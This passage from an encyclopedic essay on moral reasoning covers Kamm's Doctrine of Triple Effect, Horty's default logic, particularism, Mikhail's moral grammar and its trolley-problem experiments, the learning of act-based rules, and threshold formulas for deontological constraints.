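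Thomson's loop variant, in which the workman's body keeps the trolley from circling back to the five, requires a further distinction. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kamm distinguishes doing something in order to bring about an effect from doing it because the effect will occur. In one of her examples, a host wants to give a party but not to clean up afterwards. The host gives the party because the guests will feel indebted and help clean up, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Similarly, a bystander might turn the trolley to remove the immediate threat to the five, and do so only because the workman will stop it from coming back, without aiming to hit him. Kamm calls the resulting view the Doctrine of Triple Effect.

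In *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, Kamm (2008) reports that one commentator found her main ideas "Kammouflaged" by such fine distinctions. Intricacy alone is a weak objection, because the grammar of a language is also intricate and children still learn to follow it. John Mikhail builds on this comparison in his computational account of moral judgment.

The charge that Kamm fitted her principle to her intuitions is more serious. Adding a distinction can make a principle fit a verdict as easily as adjusting a weight can, and Kamm's instructions make such fitting more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning notes that even philosophers' verdicts on moral dilemmas can shift with the order in which they read them. Someone who refuses to dismiss any judgment as an error may therefore invent a distinction to explain what is only noise. Kamm also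 tells people to consult their own judgments and not a survey of everyone's, so a principle that fits all of one person's judgments might describe other people badly.

Comparing pairs of cases can lead to what Shelly Kagan called the additive fallacy. James Rachels described two greedy cousins, each hoping to inherit from a boy in a bath. One drowns the boy, and the other finds him already drowning and does nothing. Both seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse than letting die. The conclusion does not follow, because a feature that makes no difference here may make a large difference when other features change. To generalize from a pair of cases, a philosopher needs a theory of how the features interact. Kamm's principle is such a theory, at least for harm to bystanders. Once someone has described what causes what, the principle determines whether a harm is of the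 forbidden kind. But someone must still judge where the means stop and the good begins, and the verdict in the factory case depends on that judgment.

### Default logic

A default is a rule that holds unless something defeats it. For example, birds fly by default, so someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird may reasonably conclude that Tweety flies. Learning that Tweety is a penguin defeats that conclusion. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and a later book with the same title, John Horty used the logic of defaults to explain what moral and other reasons are. His basic theory consists of a set of facts, a set of defaults and a ranking of the defaults by priority.

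In the doctor's case, the facts are:

- P: the doctor has promised confidentiality.
- T: the patient has said that he will kill someone.

The defaults are:

- D1: if P, stay silent.
- D2: if T, warn the person.

The priority order is D1 < D2, which means that D2 ranks higher. The conclusion follows in four steps:

1. P is true, which triggers D1, and T is true, which triggers D2.
2. The doctor cannot both stay silent and warn the partner, so the two defaults conflict.
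3. D2 ranks higher than D1 and supports the opposite conclusion, so it defeats D1.
4. Nothing that ranks higher than D2 opposes it, so the doctor should warn the partner.

If the patient had only confessed to an affair, T would be false, the facts would trigger only D1, and the doctor should stay silent. With T true but the defaults unranked, the logic would allow either silence or a warning. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Reasons as Defaults* illustrates this with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One default implies that he was a pacifist and another that he was not, and only a ranking gives a single answer.

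Horty also allows facts to switch a default off. Suppose the patient is an actor who was reciting a line from a play. A further default, D3, can then remove D2 from consideration, and D1 again requires silence. This differs from defeat, because a line from a play is not even a weak reason to warn anyone. Defaults can also set the priorities. For example, one default might rank D2 above D1 if the threat is to someone's life, and another might reverse the order if it is only to someone's reputation.

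This deals with part of the problem of endless exceptions. D2 stays short however many exceptions people discover, because each exception is a separate default. The doctor also doesn't have to rule out every possible exception before acting, since D2 holds until some fact defeats it or switches it off. The exceptions may still be endless, but people can reason well with the ones they know.

The ranking also implies verdicts on cases that nobody used to draw it up. Suppose giving emergency treatment ranks above warning people of threats. Since warnings rank above confidentiality, emergency treatment must too. So if a surgeon can save an unconscious patient only by learning something the patient told their doctor in confidence, the doctor should reveal it. If people rejected that conclusion, the ranking would be wrong, or at least incomplete. The adjustable weights that can fit any set of verdicts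 don't imply any particular verdict on a new case.

But the logic doesn't supply the ranking. If someone reverses the order of D1 and D2, the same four steps lead just as rigorously to the conclusion that the doctor should let the partner die. Horty has since worked on how earlier decisions can constrain later ones, as precedents do in law. A settled judgment that some doctor was right to reveal a threat would then affect how strongly the reasons count in the next case. That makes the ranking less arbitrary, though somebody had to decide the first case without a precedent. The basic theory also compares defaults in pairs, so several weaker defaults cannot together defeat a stronger one. Once the facts, defaults and priorities are in place, everything else is fixed. People still have to judge where the defaults and priorities come from, and whether the patient's words count as saying that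 he will kill someone.

### Holism and the generalist reply

All these methods assume that general rules are worth looking for, which Dancy denies. He argues from holism, the doctrine that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. He thinks this is true of reasons of every kind. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But for someone who knows that a drug has swapped red and blue in their vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. It gives them no reason at all to believe that it is red, not even a weak or outweighed one.

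The same reversal can occur in the doctor's case. A patient's request for secrecy is normally a reason for the doctor to stay silent. But if the patient asks so that his partner will suspect nothing, the request is evidence that he means the threat, and becomes a reason to warn the partner. Other facts change how strong a reason is. The threat is a stronger reason for a warning if the patient has just bought a gun, and a weaker one if he has made the same threat every week for ten years. Followers of Ross can say that requests matter only because of some deeper duty, and that the deeper duties always count the same way. Dancy replies that even a promise may give no reason to do what one promised, and asks what follows if someone promises not to keep their next three promises.

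Dancy defends moral particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. His opponents, the generalists, reply that holism does not establish this, because the shifts may themselves follow rules. The doctor's case needs only two more defaults: one removes the usual reason for silence when the request is meant to keep a victim from finding out, and the other makes such a request a reason to warn. The request is then a reason for silence in some cases and a reason to warn in others, as holism allows, and every step follows from an explicit rule. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that Kant arguably treated happiness this way. On this reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

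Particularists answer that if holism is true, any rules that did fit all the cases would be "cosmic accidents". A pattern that has held only by accident gives no reason to expect the next case to fit it. McKeever and Ridge argue separately that the pattern is no accident. People with practical wisdom can tell what to do in a wide range of new situations. They think this would be impossible unless only finitely many features could be reasons, and only finitely many others could strengthen, weaken or cancel those reasons in regular ways. Critics object that people know many things without relying on principles, and that moral skill may not extend to completely new situations.

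Dancy compares moral experience to knowing how to use the word "and". A competent speaker understands "two and two make four" and "And what do you think you are doing?" without a definition that covers both. Similarly, experience teaches the doctor the ways a request for secrecy can matter, and so what to look out for, but it doesn't determine how the request matters this time. This plausibly describes how an experienced doctor thinks, but it doesn't show that there are no rules, since a speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks.

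Particularists also face an awkward question about which features to look at first. *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007) presses the worry that if anything can be a reason in a suitable context, pain seems to have no more standing than the colour of a shoelace. Some particularists reply that pain is bad by default. On this view, something must explain why pain is not bad in a given case, but no further explanation is needed when it is bad. The paper argues that most ways of drawing this distinction are implausible or do not solve the problem. Selim Berker raises a deeper difficulty. If, as particularists hold, no finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict, Berker doubts that it means anything to say that a consideration "counts in favour" of an act.

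All sides accept that if warning is right in one case and wrong in another, the cases must differ in some relevant way. But any two real cases differ in many ways, and a particularist doesn't have to say in advance which differences will matter. This may not be a flaw in particularism as a view about what is right, because Dancy never set out to predict anyone's verdicts. As an account of how people judge, particularism has one testable consequence. If people's judgments follow no finite set of rules, then any set that researchers fit to one group of cases should do badly on very different cases.

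## Can the use of moral rules be computed?

A finite set of rules can cover endlessly many cases, as the grammar of a language does. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) point out that every English speaker knows "Romeo loves Juliet" is a well-formed sentence and "Him loves her" is not, but few can say why. Speakers can also judge sentences they have never heard. The linguist Noam Chomsky explained this ability by rules that people follow unconsciously, and Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* that the sense of justice might be similar. Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, traces the argument to Rawls's observation that normal adults can make a potentially infinite number and variety of moral judgments after meeting only a limited range of actions and situations.

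John Mikhail, a law professor at Georgetown University, has made the most explicit attempt to turn this comparison into a model of how people apply deontological rules. He calls the rules a moral grammar. He also thinks that part of it must be innate, because children acquire it too quickly and easily to have learned all of it from experience. But people could have a moral grammar even if none of it were innate.

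### From a story to a verdict

Mikhail's model contains conversion rules, which turn the description of a case into a structured account of the act, and deontic rules, which classify the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The deontic rules would have little to work on without the conversion rules, because the usual text of the footbridge case doesn't mention consent, battery or means. The conversion has several steps, which Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, and Munneke and Szymanik (2015), in *A Non-monotonic Extension of Universal Moral Grammar Theory*, both summarize:

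1. Put the events in order of time.
2. Work out which events cause which.
3. Label the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
4. Work out what the agent intends. The presumption is that the agent is aiming at the good effect. Anything on the causal path from the act to that effect is a means, and a bad effect off the path is a side effect.
5. Pick out anything that would ordinarily be a legal wrong, such as homicide or battery. Battery is touching people without their express, implied or hypothetical consent.

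The deontic rules then apply to the result. They forbid intentional battery and intentional homicide. A rescue principle requires people to prevent deaths when they can do so easily and without breaking another basic rule. The doctrine of double effect permits an act that would otherwise be wrong if the agent intends only the good effects, the good effects outweigh the bad ones, and no better option is available. Munneke and Szymanik write the general form of such a rule as

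D(A) ↔ A(F1, …, Fn)

which means that an act A has the status D (forbidden, say) if and only if it has the features F1 to Fn.

The University of Pennsylvania Law School's *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017) contains Mikhail's diagrams of the switch and footbridge cases, which label each event with a time. The bystander acts at time 0, and *n*, *o* and *p* are intervals after that.

| Time | Switch case | Footbridge case |
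|---|---|---|
| 0 | The bystander throws the switch | The bystander throws the man (battery) |
| *n* | The train turns, so the five are safe | The train hits the man (battery) |
| *n* + *o* | The train hits the workman (battery) | The five are safe |
| *p* after the collision | The workman dies | The man dies |

In the switch case, the five are safe as soon as the train turns. It hits the workman only afterwards, so the battery and the death are both side effects. Five lives outweigh one and the bystander has no better option, so the doctrine of double effect permits the act. In the footbridge case, the train has to hit the man before the five are safe. The throw and the collision are both batteries that the bystander uses as means of saving the five, so the model classifies the act as forbidden.

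The man's death counts as a side effect even in the footbridge case, since he would stop the train even if he survived. This is an old difficulty for double effect, because someone who pushes the man could claim to intend only that his body stop the train, and to regret that he will die. Mikhail doesn't have to settle whether that person intends the death, because the person certainly intends the collision, and the man has not consented to it.

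Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) sets out twelve trolley cases that his rules should handle, many of which isolate a single condition. If the side track is empty, the rescue principle requires the bystander to turn the train. If one man is on the main track and five are on the side track, turning the train is wrong because the good effect doesn't outweigh the bad one. Turning it towards one man is also wrong if a third track is empty. A bystander may throw a man out of the train's path, even if this injures him, because the man would presumably consent. A bystander who turns the train only because he hates the man on the side track acts wrongly, even though the physical events are the same as in the ordinary switch case.

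The same few rules give all these verdicts without a separate weight for each case. But Mikhail knew the intuitive verdicts when he wrote the rules, so the match does not yet show that the rules can predict verdicts in new cases.

### Testing the grammar

Mikhail and two colleagues began running trolley experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1995, according to Mikhail's *Six Trolley Problem Experiments* (2011). One comparison of the switch and footbridge cases had 40 participants. Munneke and Szymanik summarize the findings as showing that about 90% of people permit throwing the switch and about 90% reject pushing the man. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (1998), Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke reported three experiments with 125 men and women aged 18 to 60. The participants made similar judgments, which fitted the model, but they gave widely varying principles to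 justify those judgments and consistently failed to state the principles that the model attributed to them. One participant in the early research said, "Very odd. I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario."

A much larger test followed on a website. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) analyzed answers from about 5,000 volunteers who visited between September 2003 and January 2004. Each volunteer read three dilemmas and a control case in random order. The researchers excluded anyone who permitted a death in the control case when there was a harmless alternative. They compared only first answers, so that one dilemma couldn't influence the answer to another. Of the people who read the switch case first, 89% permitted the act, compared with 11% of those who read the footbridge case first (2,646 people in total).

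The difference appeared in every group large enough to test, including men and women, believers and atheists, and people with and without some training in moral philosophy. But 2,218 of the 2,646 volunteers were American, only 24 were Indian, and everyone answered in English. Awad and colleagues' later survey found a much smaller gap, 81% against 51%. A model that forbids the push fits the earlier volunteers' judgments much better than those in the later survey.

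The switch and footbridge cases also differ in ways unrelated to double effect. Only the man on the footbridge is pushed, and only he faces a new threat rather than a redirected one. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote a second pair of cases, in which Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch to turn a train onto a looping side track. In Ned's case, which is like Thomson's loop variant, a heavy man's body would stop the train. In Oscar's case, a heavy object would stop it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. Hitting the man is thus a means of stopping the train in Ned's case and a side effect in Oscar's. Among the 2,612 people who saw one of these cases first, 56% of those who read about Ned judged the act permissible, compared with 72% of those who read about Oscar.

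Double effect predicts the direction of this difference, but most people permitted Ned to do something that Mikhail's rules forbid. Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect could be consistent with the majority's judgment about Ned, but it would then leave the 16-point gap unexplained. The gap is also compatible with most people ignoring the distinction, because it implies only that at least 16% of people would judge the two cases differently if they considered each one without having seen the other. The other 84% might give the same answer to both.

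The researchers also asked people to justify their answers. They examined the justifications of 597 people who had permitted turning the train but not shoving the man. They set aside 267 that were blank or added an assumption, such as that a man's body can't stop a train. Of the remaining 330, only 30% were sufficient, even though the researchers accepted any real difference between the cases that the person claimed to be relying on. Some of the rest mentioned a gut feeling. Others said that five lives matter more than one in the first case and that killing is wrong in the second, without explaining why they had changed principles. People who had read some moral philosophy did better, but only 41% of them gave a sufficient justification.

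The researchers discarded almost half the answers, which is awkward because anyone who really doubted that a body could stop a train had a good reason to reject the push. People would also find their verdict on the footbridge case hard to justify if a flash of emotion produced it, as Joshua Greene proposes. Emotion is a less obvious explanation in the cases of Ned and Oscar, who both only throw a switch. Few people judged these two cases differently in one sitting, so the researchers wrote to earlier participants about 20 weeks later and showed them the case they had not seen. Of the 207 who replied, a third judged Oscar's act permissible but not Ned's. Only 23 of these people gave justifications that the researchers could use, and 20 of the 23 failed to identify any difference between the cases. This fits well with the idea that people follow an unconscious rule, although 23 people is a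 small sample.

### How much the conversion step has to do

Someone who has a diagram like Mikhail's can apply the deontic rules almost mechanically, but drawing the diagram takes much more knowledge. A reader has to realize that a heavy enough man could stop the train, that the collision would kill him, and that a stranger probably wouldn't agree to be thrown off a bridge. A program that followed Mikhail's steps would need this background knowledge before it could process a new story. The problem of selection then returns at an earlier step, as the problem of how to describe the act.

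Much of this knowledge is not specific to morality. Cushman and Young (2011) argue that many patterns in moral judgment come from the ordinary processes by which people attribute causes and intentions. On their account, the difference between a means and a side effect influences moral judgment through what people think the agent intended. Mikhail can accept much of this, since a rule against intentional battery needs a concept of intention, whatever its source. But the more these general processes explain, the less a special moral grammar has to contain. Cushman (2014) adds that most psychological theories treat the doctrine of double effect as an accidental by-product of how the mind works, which may be a reason to doubt its moral importance even though it describes people's judgments well.

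Demont criticizes the presumption that agents have good intentions. He thinks it treats the pursuit of good as an innate instinct, which would mean that wrongdoers have a cognitive defect and need treatment, not punishment. This seems to read too much into the presumption, which concerns what observers assume until they learn otherwise, as they might about the man who turns the train out of hatred.

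A finding by the philosopher Joshua Knobe is harder to accommodate. In his story, the chairman of a company approves a programme that will raise profits and harm the environment, and says he doesn't care about the environment at all. Most people say he harmed it intentionally. If the programme instead helps the environment and he is equally indifferent, most people say he did not help it intentionally. Mikhail's procedure would classify the harm as an unintended side effect, because the chairman's only aim is profit.

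Munneke and Szymanik tried to explain this by replacing the model's classical logic with a non-monotonic one, in which new information can withdraw a conclusion, as in Horty's logic of defaults. Their revised rule is

D(A) ↔ A(F1, …, Fn) ∧ ¬ab

where ¬ab means that nothing about the case is abnormal. In particular, a bad act is impermissible if nothing alleviates it, and a good act is permissible if nothing aggravates it. People assume that there are no alleviations or aggravations until they find evidence of one.

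For example, someone who hears that a burglar robbed a pharmacy will conclude that he acted wrongly. If it turns out that he took medicine because he had no other way to save his wife's life, that conclusion no longer follows, and some people would even call him a hero. The bystander in the switch case doesn't intend the workman's death, and this is an alleviation. Munneke and Szymanik suggest that the chairman's lack of intention would also be an excuse, and that people who condemn him deny him this excuse by insisting that he acted intentionally.

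If so, people should attribute more intention to the agent when they think worse of the act. Munneke and Szymanik tested this on 241 Americans, 12 of whom they excluded for failing control questions. Each participant read one of eight versions of the story, which varied in whether the agent was a chief executive or a loving father, whether he cared about the damage, and whether the damage was one destroyed tree or severe harm to the environment. Participants rated how far he intended the damage and how immoral his act was, both on scales from 0 to 100. The average intention rating was 73 for the tree and 80 for the environment. Religious participants judged the act more harshly than others (51 against 42) and saw more intention in it (84 against 73). Whether the agent was a father and whether he cared made no detectable difference.

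These results fit the proposal, but they would fit almost any theory in which condemning an act makes it look more intentional. The correlation between the two ratings was also weak, at 0.28, so each accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. The experiment did not test the non-monotonic part of the theory, because nobody was given new information and a chance to change their mind. A better test would be to tell people about the burglary, record their verdicts, and only then mention his wife.

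The revised rule has the same weakness as Holton's "that's it" clause, because nobody has listed what "abnormal" covers. Munneke and Szymanik accept that further research has to discover what counts as an alleviation and when. Until then, their rule can explain why people change a verdict but can't predict which facts will change it.

### Cases and people the rules leave out

Mikhail's rules cover physical harm to strangers, but not the doctor who has promised to keep a patient's secret or most of Ross's other duties. Bartels (2008) warns that a theory developed from responses to trolley problems may not generalize. He found that moral judgment depends heavily on context, and that explaining it requires accounting for people's emotional reactions, the number of lives at stake, and how much each person relies on emotion.

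Mikhail replies that the concepts of battery and homicide apply far beyond trolleys. In *Any Animal Whatever*, he examined 25 scenarios that Greene and others had used to study emotional responses to moral dilemmas. In 22 of them, the act met the basic legal definition of purposeful battery or intentional homicide. Two others described rape and sexual battery, and the last described a negligent failure. So the conversion rules identify something these varied stories share, which a theory that mentions only emotion would miss. But recognizing an act as battery does not determine the final verdict, since the bystander at the switch commits battery too. The reply also does not address promises.

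Martin objects that even in trolley cases, people's judgments depend on factors that aren't in the rules. Their judgments vary with their sex, and they favour the young, relatives, and members of their own group. Martin argues that either the moral grammar has the wrong rules or a grammar is the wrong model of moral judgment.

Martin's objection is stronger for some of these factors than for others. In Hauser and colleagues' data, 61% of women and 49% of men judged Ned's act permissible, while 75% of women and 68% of men judged Oscar's permissible. Women were more permissive in both cases, but both sexes distinguished between the two acts, so they may share a rule while something else affects how readily they judge an act permissible. Favouring relatives is not a serious problem for deontologists, many of whom believe in special duties to family, and Mikhail could add such a duty to the grammar.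 It would be hard for him to add a duty to favour one's own group without giving up the idea that the grammar contains only principles people would endorse on reflection.

Mikhail can instead borrow a distinction from linguistics. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes, and linguists don't revise the grammar to include them. Similarly, a theory of moral grammar need only explain considered judgments, those that reflect the underlying competence rather than bias or inattention. Demont warns that if the psychologists who build the theory also decide which judgments are good evidence, and change their minds as the theory develops, its predictions may be trivially true. For example, someone could dismiss the 56% who permitted Ned's act as mistaken. To prevent this, researchers would have to say in advance what makes a judgment unreliable, such as the participant failing a comprehension question.

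Mikhail follows Rawls in hoping that the principles that explain people's moral judgments can also be justified, partly because free and equal people would rationally choose them. Demont replies that when principles and judgments match, any "ought" in the result must already have been in the principles or the judgments.

### Learning the scope of a rule

Hauser and colleagues' volunteers were mostly adults with decades to learn from others, so their agreement does not show that the rules are innate. In *Is Morality Innate*, Prinz (2007) accepts that people everywhere seem to have moral rules, but finds the evidence for an innate morality unpersuasive. Demont objects that Mikhail takes the concept of battery from legal definitions, and that it is hard to imagine what would show that a young child already grasps "hypothetical consent". If children learn the concept instead, the theory needs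 an account of how.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have proposed a computational account of moral rules in general. Adults rarely explain to children exactly what a rule covers. A child who sees another child get into trouble for putting a block on a shelf has to guess whether the rule forbids only putting blocks there or also leaving them there. Nichols calls the narrower kind of rule act-based and the wider kind consequence-based. Deontological constraints are mostly act-based. For example, the duty not to kill is not a duty to minimize killing.

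Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that children could work out which rule is in force by statistical reasoning. Suppose that half of all violations of the wider rule would involve leaving a block on the shelf rather than putting one there. Under that rule, the chance that three randomly chosen violations would all involve putting a block there would be ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 8. Under the narrower rule, it would be 1. A learner who initially thought the two rules equally likely should now favour the narrower one by 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. The child can infer that leaving a block is allowed without being told, because none of the violations involves leaving one, and this evidence gets stronger with each new violation that fits the pattern. In transcripts of adults talking to young children, the researchers found that nearly all the violations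 the adults mentioned were things somebody had done, rather than things somebody had allowed to happen.

In the researchers' experiments, however, adults inferred an act-based rule after seeing only one violation. By the figures above, one violation should move the odds only to 2 to 1. So people seem to expect rules to be act-based before they have much evidence, as they would if the expectation were innate. But Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols (2017) suggested in *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules* that people learn this expectation too, by generalizing from the many act-based rules they already know.

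To test this, Ayars and Nichols had participants learn three unfamiliar rules from examples of violations. One group learned act-based rules, from examples of people producing a forbidden outcome. The other group learned consequence-based rules, which people broke by allowing the outcome. All participants then had to work out the scope of a new rule, and those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that it also prohibited allowing the outcome. In a second experiment, learning three consequence-based rules had more effect than learning one. In a third, participants who had read about laws that punish people even for accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

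The experiments show that examples can change what adults expect of a rule within a single session. They don't show that children begin without any expectation, because an innate bias could be flexible as well. Learners also need some concepts to start with. To consider whether a rule covers only intentional acts, they must be able to tell intentional acts from accidents. Nichols can agree with Cushman and Young that this ability is part of how people understand behaviour in general, and conclude that it requires no innate moral rules.

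Double effect would be harder to learn in this way than the distinction between doing and allowing, because children seldom encounter a harm that somebody foresees, regrets and causes anyway for the sake of a greater good. If nearly all the wrongs they hear about are intended, the same arithmetic should still lead them to rules against intended harm, but adults who blame people for harm they foresaw and did not intend would give them evidence for a wider rule. The two theories differ more clearly in what they predict about upbringing. If people learn to distinguish doing from allowing, children whose parents blamed them as often for allowing harm as for causing it should grow up to draw the distinction less sharply. If the distinction is innate, such an upbringing should weaken it much less.

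## How much good outweighs a duty?

Mikhail's rules forbid throwing a man off a footbridge whether the train threatens five people or five thousand. Ross would have thought this too rigid. He rejected absolutism, which he called "out-and-out intuitionism", and denied that any duty takes precedence over another in every case. He still held that non-maleficence is more binding than beneficence, so that people may not in general steal from one person to give alms to another. He also thought keeping a promise normally comes before doing good, unless the good is very great and the promise "comparatively trivial".

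In *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, McNaughton argues that most of these judgments don't require one duty to outrank another. The weight of beneficence in a choice depends only on how much more good one act would do than the other. Let G be this surplus, and let d be the weight of a promise that stands in the way. Breaking the promise is right only if

G > d

If fidelity is a separate duty, d is more than zero, and a small enough surplus won't justify breaking a promise. People who refuse to break a promise for a slightly better result therefore need not rank fidelity above beneficence. When someone could kill one person to save one other, the surplus is zero if, as Ross assumed, a death is equally bad whether or not somebody deliberately caused it. Even a very light duty not to kill would then be enough to rule out the killing.

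Ross's remark about trivial promises suggests a stronger view. McNaughton explains it by ranking promises from casual to solemn and benefits from small to large. Fidelity would be weightier in kind if only a large benefit could justify breaking a fairly casual promise, and no benefit could justify breaking a very solemn one. McNaughton doubts this about promises, because averting a bad enough disaster would seem to justify breaking any of them. He finds the view more plausible for harm, since people may inflict a slight harm to avert a disaster but perhaps may never kill an innocent child. The good that the killing would do would still count in its favour, but could never be enough to justify it. A theory of *prima facie* duties can therefore contain something close to an absolute constraint.

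### Strict priority

One duty has strict priority over another if it wins whenever the two conflict, however much is at stake on the other side. *Bounded Morality* (2026) expresses a set of absolute rules as a value V for each course of action A:

- V(A) = the total good that A produces over time, if A breaks no rule
- V(A) = −∞, if A breaks a rule

Anyone using this formula can discard every act that breaks a rule and choose the best of the rest, without fitting weights for the rules. But if every available act breaks a rule, they all have a value of minus infinity and the formula cannot rank them. *Bounded Morality* points out that this becomes more likely when people consider more of those affected and look further ahead. A doctor can probably keep every promise of confidentiality and protect everyone in her care if she has one patient, but with a thousand she may eventually hear one threaten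 another and be unable to do both.

Strict priority can also apply to only some comparisons. Wonnell's *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency* (2011) reports that the legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina give lives strict priority over money. That settles conflicts between lives and property, but not conflicts with lives on both sides.

### Three threshold formulas

Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), propose "mathematical threshold functions" to decide when an act may infringe a constraint. They want to give threshold deontology the rigour of economic analysis. Suppose an act kills k people and saves s others, and all lives count equally. Some simple functions are:

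- **Additive:** s − k ≥ D. The act must save at least D more people than it kills.
- **Multiplicative:** s ≥ R × k. The act must save at least R people for each one it kills.
- **Mixed:** s ≥ R × k + D. The act must save R people for each one it kills, and D more.

The table gives the smallest number of people an act must save under each formula, with numbers chosen for illustration.

| People killed | Additive (D = 10) | Multiplicative (R = 10) | Mixed (R = 5, D = 5) |
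|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 10,000 | 5,005 |

When an act kills one person, an additive threshold of 10 and a multiplicative threshold of 11 both require it to save 11 people. Trolley cases with one victim therefore cannot distinguish such thresholds, however many people answer. *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a study designed to distinguish them, which found that people's judgments followed the ratio of people saved to people killed.

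The additive formula has the odd consequence that whether killings are permissible can depend on whether they count as one act or two. With D at 10, killing one person to save ten is wrong, because the net gain is nine. Killing two people to save twenty is permissible, because the net gain is 18. Yet the larger act may just be the smaller one done twice. Imagine that kidnappers hold ten hostages in each of two buildings and demand one innocent death for each group. An official who decides about one building at a time must refuse twice, while an official who deals with both in a single order may have both victims killed. Under the multiplicative formula, both officials get the same verdict. The killings are permissible if the rule requires ten people saved for each one killed, and wrong if it requires 11. So the additive formula, unlike the multiplicative one, needs a theory of what counts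 as one act.

The mixed formula has the same problem as the additive one. With the numbers in the table, killing one person to save nine is wrong, but killing two to save 18 is permissible. The mixed formula does better with large numbers, where an additive threshold hardly matters and could permit killing 1,000 people to save 1,010, which few deontologists would accept.

A fixed ratio may be too rigid, however. Wonnell suggests that someone might allow killing ten innocent people only if it saved 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The same person might approve of an atomic bomb that killed 10 million people and saved the human race of 7 billion, a ratio of only 700 to 1. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 10 million would presumably have died anyway, which makes killing them easier to justify. If the person would still make both judgments after allowing for this, a mixed formula with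 R at 500 and D at 5,000 fits them. It requires saving 10,000 people to justify killing ten, and just over 5 billion to justify killing 10 million. But the formula has two free parameters and only two judgments to fit. Wonnell thinks the two cases are "morally separate" and that no linear formula will cover them.

### The charge of arbitrariness

The legal philosopher Michael Moore called himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. Larry Alexander challenged this position in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), and later asked whether the threshold for killing is 2 lives, 20, 200 or 2,000, and why.

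Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, turned this question into an argument that threshold deontology is inconsistent. Terrorists threaten to kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one hostage, Act 2 is murdering one person to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which would save everyone on a hijacked plane. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is not. Ellis lists four claims that such a person seems bound to accept:

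1. There is some number of hostages, n, at which the murder stops being wrong.
2. Any choice of n is arbitrary.
3. The difference between right and wrong lies at n.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

These claims cannot all be true. The conflict is clearest near the threshold. If n is 50 and there are 49 hostages, the murder is wrong and all 49 must be left to die. If the terrorists seize one more person, the murder becomes permissible. In a case that Alexander uses against threshold deontology, someone who is one life short of the threshold puts another person in danger, commits the murder and saves everyone else. A deontologist can reply that lives don't count towards the threshold if somebody endangered them in order to reach it. But this adds another exception to the rule, and it doesn't help when the fiftieth person ends up in danger by accident.

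Ellis thinks the problem is more than a lack of precision. A driver taking a heart-attack patient to hospital along empty roads may have a good excuse for speeding. Nobody can say exactly how ill the patient must be, but people know what to consider, because the excuse appeals to the same aim as the speed limit, which is to protect life and limb. But for a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself, while saving the hostages' lives counts as a result to be achieved. Ellis concludes that the two have no common measure. He thinks appealing to the judgment of a wise person only renames the problem, since "there can be judgement only where there is something to be judged about".

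Ellis infers too quickly that considerations that differ in kind have no common measure. People compare a higher salary with living near their friends, and some of these comparisons are easy even without a formula. On Ross's view, asking why n is 50 is asking how much the duty not to murder weighs. Any theory with several basic considerations faces questions like this, as Rawls's priority problem shows. But Ellis is right that nobody has derived the number. Thomas Nagel mentioned the deaths of fifty innocent people as an evil large enough to justify killing one, but only as an example.

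Alexander also objects that people who are not "resources for others" below the threshold suddenly become so above it. Johnson (2020), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, replies that the constraint still applies above the threshold, where breaking it is a permissible infringement rather than a violation. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, adds that someone who tortures an innocent person to save a city ought to apologize or make amends afterwards. These replies explain why the victim still matters, but they don't help locate the threshold.

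### Vague thresholds and sliding scales

The most popular reply to Ellis is that the threshold is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald. Likewise, the murder may become gradually less wrong from Act 1 to Act 400, with no last wrong act. Ellis accepts for the sake of argument that wrongness comes in degrees. He says there could be a murder between Act 56 and Act 57 that saves 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel.

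Vagueness makes the extra hostage less troubling, since one more life no longer turns a clearly wrong act into a clearly right one. But it doesn't explain why the blurred region is between 50 and 60 lives instead of between 7 and 20, which Ellis finds just as arbitrary as a sharp line. People's agreement about colours settles roughly where red ends and orange begins, but Ellis thinks agreement cannot settle a moral question, because a person must be able to ask whether the whole group is wrong.

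Cook accepts the appeal to agreement. Moore had compared a constraint to a dam, which holds the water back until it reaches the top. Cook thinks this makes the sudden change at a single point inexplicable, and replaces the point with a range. Killing one person might be wrong if it saves fewer than 50 lives, optional if it saves between 50 and 100, and required if it saves more than 100. People hesitate in the middle cases and wouldn't blame someone for either choice. Cook would put the lower boundary where people, on average, become unsure what to do, and the upper one where they become sure again. He doesn't think this is arbitrary, because threshold deontology is supposed to capture common-sense morality.

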